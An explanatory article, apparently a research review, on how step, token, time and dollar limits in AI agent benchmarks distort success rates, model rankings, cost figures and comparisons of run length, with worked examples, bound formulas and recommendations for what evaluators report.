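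METR tested a larger token limit on Claude Opus 4.5. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that the model's performance curve in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold had not clearly flattened by the original limit of 8 million tokens. When METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, the preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR also reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had 32 million tokens per attempt, improved only modestly after the first 5 million.

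The fourfold increase in the token limit for Opus 4.5 is much larger than Reveree's increase, and the tasks were the same at both limits, so this is better evidence that ability was the constraint. But it covers only one model and one scaffold, and METR published no figures for the longer runs. Some agents may also have stopped before they needed the extra tokens. METR suggests that prompting the agents not to give up early might have improved their results in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

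### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how tight the original limits were. Opus 4.6 used an average of 39 steps on iOSWorld's memory tasks, so a 30-step limit would have cut off many runs that were going well. METR's limit of 8 million tokens was apparently more than enough for nearly every task that Opus 4.5 could solve. Raising the limit by the same percentage can therefore turn many failures into successes on one benchmark and almost none on another.

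Longer tasks need more tokens even when the agent works efficiently. For each of 289 security and software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled human would need. When a task would take a human ten times as long, the agent needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed the simulated corporate attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

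The same relationship suggests that something besides tokens also limits agents on the security tasks. If tokens were the only limit, a budget 20 times as large should have let agents handle tasks at least 20 times as long, but the best models' time horizon grew only about sevenfold. This calculation is rough, because the relationship is based on the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, and the tasks may not be long enough to measure the new horizon well. Still, it is consistent with the idea that more tokens put harder tasks within reach, but agents fail some of those tasks for other reasons.

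Newer models generally do more with a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than their successors. In the simulated corporate attack, the oldest of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving at a low level. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off only after completing most of the attack. A 2025 model's failure to benefit from a higher limit is therefore weak evidence that a current model wouldn't benefit.

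AISI found that extra tokens helped most on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. A lack of such checks may be why HealthBench scores barely improved, but it can't explain the Reveree result, because agents there can test their ideas on the program and find out immediately whether a flag is correct.

The size of the budget is a more likely explanation for Reveree. Even its raised limit of $5 was low compared with the cost of AISI's runs on security tasks, which include reverse engineering. With a limit of 50 million tokens, those runs cost about $10 on average and up to almost $60. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models, including GPT-5, on AISI's short security tasks and found that all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, though some perhaps only slowly.

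Spending more on failures eventually stops being worthwhile. Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI explains that this should fall at first as a higher limit allows more successes, then rise as hopeless runs use up more money. On Reveree, Opus 4.7 cost $2.11 per solved challenge at the original limit. Rerunning its 28 failures at $5 each would have cost up to $140 for four more successes, or up to $35 per additional success. Continuing those runs from their saved state would have cost at most another $2 each, or $14 per additional success if the same number had succeeded.

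An affordable and more decisive test of the competence wall would be to rerun the same 28 failures with a $50 limit on each and enough planner rounds to use it. This would cost at most $1,400. Repeating them at the original $3 limit would add at most $84 and show how many of the rescues were luck.

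## How do limits distort scores and comparisons?

Most benchmark users can't afford to repeat failed runs with a higher limit, so they rely on the published scores. The limit affects those scores in several ways, and it affects some models more than others.

### How far off could a score be?

Evaluators usually count a run as a failure if it reaches a limit before the agent finishes. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026), for example, gives coding agents 250 steps and two hours per task, and counts runs that exceed the time limit as unresolved. Some of these runs might have succeeded without the limit, so the score may be too low, by at most the share of runs counted this way.

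Suppose that N runs include S successes and L runs that reached the limit unsolved. With no limit, those L runs might all have failed or all have succeeded, so:

S / N ≤ success rate without a limit ≤ (S + L) / N

The bounds differ by L / N, the share of all runs that reached the limit unsolved. In the earlier example, both bounds are 60% for agent A, whose failures were all wrong answers. For agent B, whose four unsolved runs all reached the limit, the bounds are 60% and 100%.

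The next table applies the formula to iOSWorld's five frontier models, using the runs with both screenshots and text.

| Task type | Runs (N) | Passed (S) | Unsolved at the limit (L) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-app | 135 | 106 | 4 | 79% | 81% |
| Multi-app | 300 | 71 | 126 | 24% | 66% |
| Memory | 230 | 66 | 85 | 29% | 66% |
| All | 665 | 243 | 215 | 37% | 69% |

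The limit barely changes the single-app score, but without a limit the multi-app score could be anywhere from a quarter to two-thirds.

The lower bound assumes that further work would not undo any success. This assumption matters only for runs that were still going at the limit and passed anyway. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied such reversals by replaying about 6,000 coding-agent runs and grading intermediate versions of the code. The changes DeepSeek-V4-Flash made after its own tests first passed broke more correct fixes than they repaired incorrect ones, so stopping at that point would have raised its success rate by 1.7 percentage points. For Qwen3.6-27B, later changes helped more than they hurt. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) found that in 10.6% of 914 SWE-agent runs that failed because of poor edits, the agent had reached a correct or nearly correct fix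 and then spoiled it.

The upper bound assumes that all the other failures would still have been failures, which can be wrong if an agent answers too soon because it has no steps left. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) tested agents that answer questions by searching a memory store. It repeated the runs that had made exactly two searches under a low step limit, this time with a limit of six steps. With Qwen3-8B, wrong answers within a budget of two searches fell from 38.5% to 9.6% of all runs, while runs that exceeded the budget rose from zero to 37.7%. Many of the original wrong answers had apparently come from agents that would have kept searching. The original records showed no runs over budget, so both bounds would have equalled the original success rate, but the success rate rose by 1.7 points under the higher limit.

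### Why the upper bound is not a forecast

The upper bound assumes that every cut-off run would have succeeded, which can be unrealistic. On WorldBench, for example, EuroLLM-9B succeeded in 10.8% of its runs and hit the cap in 58%, so its upper bound could be as high as 68.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 49.2% and hit the cap in 10%, so its upper bound is at most 59.2%. The weakest model could therefore have the highest upper bound, because more of its outcomes are unknown.

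A better estimate uses a rescue rate q, the fraction of cut-off runs that would succeed if allowed to continue. The score is then (S + qL) / N. For iOSWorld, a rescue rate of 10%, like GPT-5's on Reveree, would give 40%, and a rate of 45%, like Opus 4.6's between steps 30 and 50 on memory tasks, would give 51%. Neither rate comes from running all five models past step 50, but both results are far below 69%.

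*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to turn a language model's ability at a task into something cheaper to run. Some runs improved substantially when allowed to continue past that budget, but most agents still fell short of what the language model could do directly.

### Equal steps, tokens or dollars

The unit of the limit can decide which model comes first. Suppose that models E, F and G can all complete a task if nothing stops them:

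| Model | Steps needed | Tokens needed | Price per million tokens | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 20 | 1.2 million | $2.00 | $2.40 |
| F | 40 | 0.8 million | $3.00 | $2.40 |
| G | 50 | 2 million | $0.50 | $1.00 |

Only E succeeds with a limit of 30 steps, only F with a limit of one million tokens, and only G with a limit of $1.50.

Real models differ by at least this much. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), ten models attempted hacking challenges. Most averaged 40 to 60 steps per run, but average token use ranged from 8.8 million for Grok Code Fast 1 to 58.1 million for MiMo-V2 Flash. A 20-million-token limit would probably have stopped most of MiMo's runs and few of Grok's. In Fan and colleagues' comparison of coding scaffolds, Agentless with Qwen3-32B came first under a token budget but third under a budget for the model's response time.

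Token counts aren't directly comparable across models either, because models divide text into tokens differently. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore recommends reporting costs in dollars, along with the prices used. But dollar figures can also depend on how costs are calculated. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan (2026) analyzed 58,197 records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found that reported costs differed from standardized token-based estimates by a factor of up to 11.7. If scaffolds calculate costs differently, the same $1 limit could allow one agent to do much more work than another.

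Agents given the same budget don't all use the same amount of it, since some quit early. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) sets a target of 100 million tokens per task and, if an agent stops sooner, resumes the session from where it left off. This makes it easier to compare what agents achieve with the same amount of computation, but the test no longer shows whether they stop at the right time.

### Time limits measure speed as well

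Suppose a task has a 15-minute limit and an agent needs 12 minutes, eight of them waiting for the model to reply. If the provider's servers take 50% longer to reply the next day, the wait grows to 12 minutes and the run needs 16. The agent now fails, although it would have taken the same actions.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that slow replies and retries used up working time on Terminal-Bench 2, and that running several tasks at once slowed the downloads that most tasks need. Removing the limits on time and memory raised scores by about 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a few tasks that had repeatedly timed out.

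Faster servers would also help some models more than others. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, tested agents under several time limits. At the shorter limits, the median run spent 93–99% of its time in model calls for the GPT models and 32–73% for the Claude models. If model calls became twice as fast, an agent that spends 95% of its time on them could do about 1.9 times as much work before the limit, compared with 1.3 times for an agent that spends 50%.

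Some score gaps between scaffolds also reflect differences in speed. Buchanan and colleagues compared OpenAI's Codex scaffold with Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's own scaffold. Under the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex. When the limits were 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared, and the gap for GPT-5.4 Mini shrank from 30 points to five. The standard scores could easily mislead someone choosing a scaffold for overnight work.

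### When the order changes and when it doesn't

Changing the size of a limit can change how models rank, even when the unit stays the same. *SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents in 3D scenes, graded saved checkpoints as if the limit had been anywhere from 10 to 150 steps. As the limit increased, overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points, depending on the model and its settings, and the ranking changed. Scores on camera tasks rose by 15.7 to 79.2 points. On tasks with jointed objects, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 6.1, so extra steps sometimes made the result worse.

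Other benchmarks are less sensitive to limits. *AlphaDiana* (2026) regraded its runs under 17 lower time limits. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, at least one lower limit preserved 99% or more of the original accuracy. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compared a plain web agent with agents that learn skills or store memories. The agents' ranking stayed largely the same when the plain agent's limit rose from 15 steps to 20 and the others' from 10 to 15.

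These results are compatible. Lowering a limit that most runs never approach can leave scores nearly unchanged, and raising the limit slightly for every agent may improve all their scores by similar amounts. Limits are most likely to distort a ranking when models have similar scores but very different limit-hit rates. If the bounds' assumptions hold and one model's lower bound is above another's upper bound, removing the limit would not reverse their order.

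### Automatic submission favors early edits

Automatic submission can give credit only for work the agent has done before the limit. Suppose two agents would each take 60 steps to fix a bug and finish testing, but the limit is 50. The first makes the right edit at step 10, then tests it. The second spends longer reading the code and would not make the same edit until step 55. With automatic submission, only the first agent passes. Without it, both fail, and with a 60-step limit, both pass.

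A tight limit with automatic submission could reward early editing, which is more common among weaker agents. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that waited longer before their first edit had higher success rates (a correlation of 0.68 across 19 agents), while agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing had lower ones (−0.78). Stronger models may simply tend to read first, so these correlations don't show that waiting causes success, but the limit would still put agents that read first at a disadvantage.

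Refusing to grade unfinished runs penalizes agents that finish a usable version and keep trying to improve it. *TML-Bench* (2026), a data science benchmark, counts a run that exceeds its time limit as a timeout even if the agent has already produced a submission file.

Coding agents often keep working after their own tests pass. In Yang and colleagues' tests with mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed, and these accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80–87% of those runs, it submitted the patch it already had. If a run had hit a limit during those 18 commands, automatic submission would usually have produced the same grade as the full run.

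How much a limit affects scores depends on where it falls. In the original *SWE-agent* experiments, the agent chose to submit in most of the runs that solved their task, typically between turns 10 and 20. The $4 limit usually took effect between turns 30 and 40, so automatic submission at the limit could have added only a minority of the successes.

### Truncated failures look cheaper

A limit also cuts off the longest runs, so failures look shorter and cheaper than they would be without the limit. Suppose five failed runs would have lasted 20, 40, 80, 150 and 300 steps, an average of 118. With a 50-step limit, they are recorded as 20, 40, 50, 50 and 50 steps, an average of 42.

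The effect on token use is larger than the effect on run length because the scaffold resends the history at each step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the history fits in the context window, the five full runs would average about 24 million tokens and the truncated runs about 1.9 million. Recorded token use would then be only about a twelfth of the full amount, while recorded length is about a third.

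A median is more robust than an average. If fewer than half of the failed runs reach the limit, the limit doesn't change their median length. In the example, three of the five failed runs reached the limit, so the median falls from 80 steps to 50.

Scaffolds' built-in caps also make run lengths difficult to compare. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) compares recorded runs from several scaffolds, including RepairAgent, which allows 40 steps, and OpenHands, which allows 100. A failed RepairAgent run can't be recorded as longer than 40 steps, even if it would have continued to 60 without the cap. Caps also affect estimates of wasted computation. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, 12.4% of all computation went on 55 tasks that none of the agents solved. Any run on those tasks that ended at a limit would have used more computation without one.

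Leaving out incomplete runs can hide how long agents keep working after an error they never recover from. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench in *Failure as a Process*. Of 5,040 possible runs, they excluded 1,197 that had ended abnormally or failed to complete, mainly because of infrastructure or scaffold problems. In 82% of the 1,184 failures they analyzed, the agent kept working after such an error. If the excluded runs included timeouts, the analysis would be missing some of the longest examples of this behavior.

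### Are failed runs really longer?

Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed coding runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the scaffold and benchmark. Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that failed runs were longer when they compared each agent's own runs, but successful runs were longer when they compared different agents on the same task.

An invented example with two agents and three tasks shows how this can happen:

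| Task | Careful agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Solved in 30 steps | Solved in 20 steps |
| Medium | Solved in 50 steps | Failed after 40 steps |
| Hard | Failed after 70 steps | Failed after 60 steps |

Each agent's failed runs are longer than its successful ones because it fails on the harder tasks, which take more steps. The careful agent averages 40 steps when it succeeds and 70 when it fails, and the hasty agent averages 20 and 50. But on the medium task, the only one that one agent solves and the other fails, the successful run is longer.

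To control for difficulty, Mehtiyev and Assunção used only tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. On each task, they compared the average length of the successful runs with that of the failed runs.

However, this compares different agents, and successful runs come more often from strong agents, which may work more thoroughly on everything. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the data can't show whether the same agent takes longer when it fails the same task. In *Multi-step SWE*, passing and failing sessions with the same model and stage lasted about equally long, so most of the relationship may disappear once both are held constant.

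Step limits distort comparisons between the lengths of successful and failed runs. Suppose that, without a limit, an agent succeeds in two runs, after 20 and 60 steps, and fails in two others, after 30 and 100. Its successes average 40 steps and its failures 65, so failures are 63% longer. A 50-step limit turns the 60-step success into a 50-step failure and cuts the 100-step failure to 50. Successes now average 20 steps and failures 43, so failures are 117% longer. The limit shortens the average failure but widens the relative gap because it also removes the longer success.

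A limit can produce the opposite result in comparisons between agents. If one agent fails a task at its 40-step limit and another, with a 100-step limit, solves it in 60, the successful run is longer. That could happen even if the first agent needed only five more steps. Mehtiyev and Assunção used leaderboard submissions from eight scaffolds, and neither of their comparisons separates runs that reached a limit from runs that ended on their own. Three of the agents were also missing between one and 57 runs because of timeouts or infrastructure failures. Different limits could therefore explain part of the reversal, but it is unknown how much.

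The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. *Coherence Collapse* found that incoherent editing was more common in longer runs, but the agents may have run longer because they were already struggling with the task.

### The case for limits as part of the task

Users pay for an agent's steps and have to wait for them. If someone will spend only $1 on a task, an agent that needs $10 to succeed is no use to them. A score at a stated budget directly measures how often the agent succeeds within that budget.

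Some benchmarks set limits partly to encourage agents to work more efficiently. *CodeClash* (2025), where coding agents compete over several rounds, allows 30 steps and $1 per round. The cost limit is meant to discourage agents from loading entire files or repeatedly printing large outputs. After each step, the scaffold shows the agent how many steps and how much money it has used, so it can plan. Agents almost never reach the cost limit.

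Different limits can also test different abilities. *TML-Bench* gives agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds because building a quick first model is a different skill from improving one over time. A low score at 240 seconds therefore measures the first skill, and isn't a distorted measure of what an agent can do in 1,200 seconds. *Agent in a Bottle* also treats managing a token budget as a separate ability.

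Other tasks have real deadlines, such as pressing a key before a computer finishes starting up. *ARE* (2025) includes timed tasks in which the environment's clock advances while the model generates its reply. Frontier models did poorly on these because they reasoned for a long time. *ARE* also reports runs in which every action takes exactly one second, which removes the effect of the model's speed. With both results, readers can see whether an agent chose the wrong action or chose the right one too late.

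This argument is strongest when the limit resembles one that a user would set and the agent knows about it. Many benchmarks don't meet those conditions. Buchanan and colleagues call a fixed budget an arbitrary operating point, and the instructions for SWE-bench's leaderboard runs don't mention the limits. An agent can't plan around a limit it doesn't know about, so its score partly depends on whether its usual way of working fits within that limit. Even with a well-chosen limit, the score applies only to that budget. For example, iOSWorld's frontier models passed 37% of runs within 50 steps, which doesn't show that they could pass only 37% with more steps.

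### What evaluators should report

A reader who cares about a particular budget needs the score and cost at that budget. A reader who cares about ability needs to know how much the limit could have changed the score. A report can serve both by including:

- **Every limit.** This covers the unit, what counts as a step or token, when the scaffold checks the limit, and whether the agent knew about it. *GateTruth* (2026), a hardware design benchmark, checks even its time limit only between calls.
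- **How each model's runs ended.** The report should give successes and failures separately for each ending. It also needs a rule for borderline cases. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) counts a run that exceeds two limits once, and treats a submission on the last allowed turn as complete.
- **Limit endings as a share of all runs and of failed runs.** With the number of runs and successes, readers can calculate the bounds themselves.
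- **A check for loops.** This should cover successful runs as well as those that reached the limit.
- **Cost per attempt and per success.** Kapoor and colleagues publish accuracy alongside cost and mark the agents with the best accuracy for their cost.
- **Scores at several limits.** *OWE-Bench* reports each model's score, the share of the time limit it used and the share of its runs that the limit stopped, at every limit tested.

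An evaluator who has runs under a high limit can work out the scores at lower limits without new runs. Yang and colleagues extend this to unfinished work by grading intermediate versions of the code. Comparing two limits on the same runs also removes much of the random variation between attempts. In one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons of a stopping rule with full runs, detecting a two-point difference would take 56 tasks using the same runs, but 1,184 using separate ones.

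Evaluators who tell agents their limit still need new runs for each limit. When *OWE-Bench* changed only the time limit and the time stated in the instructions, the agents worked for different lengths of time.
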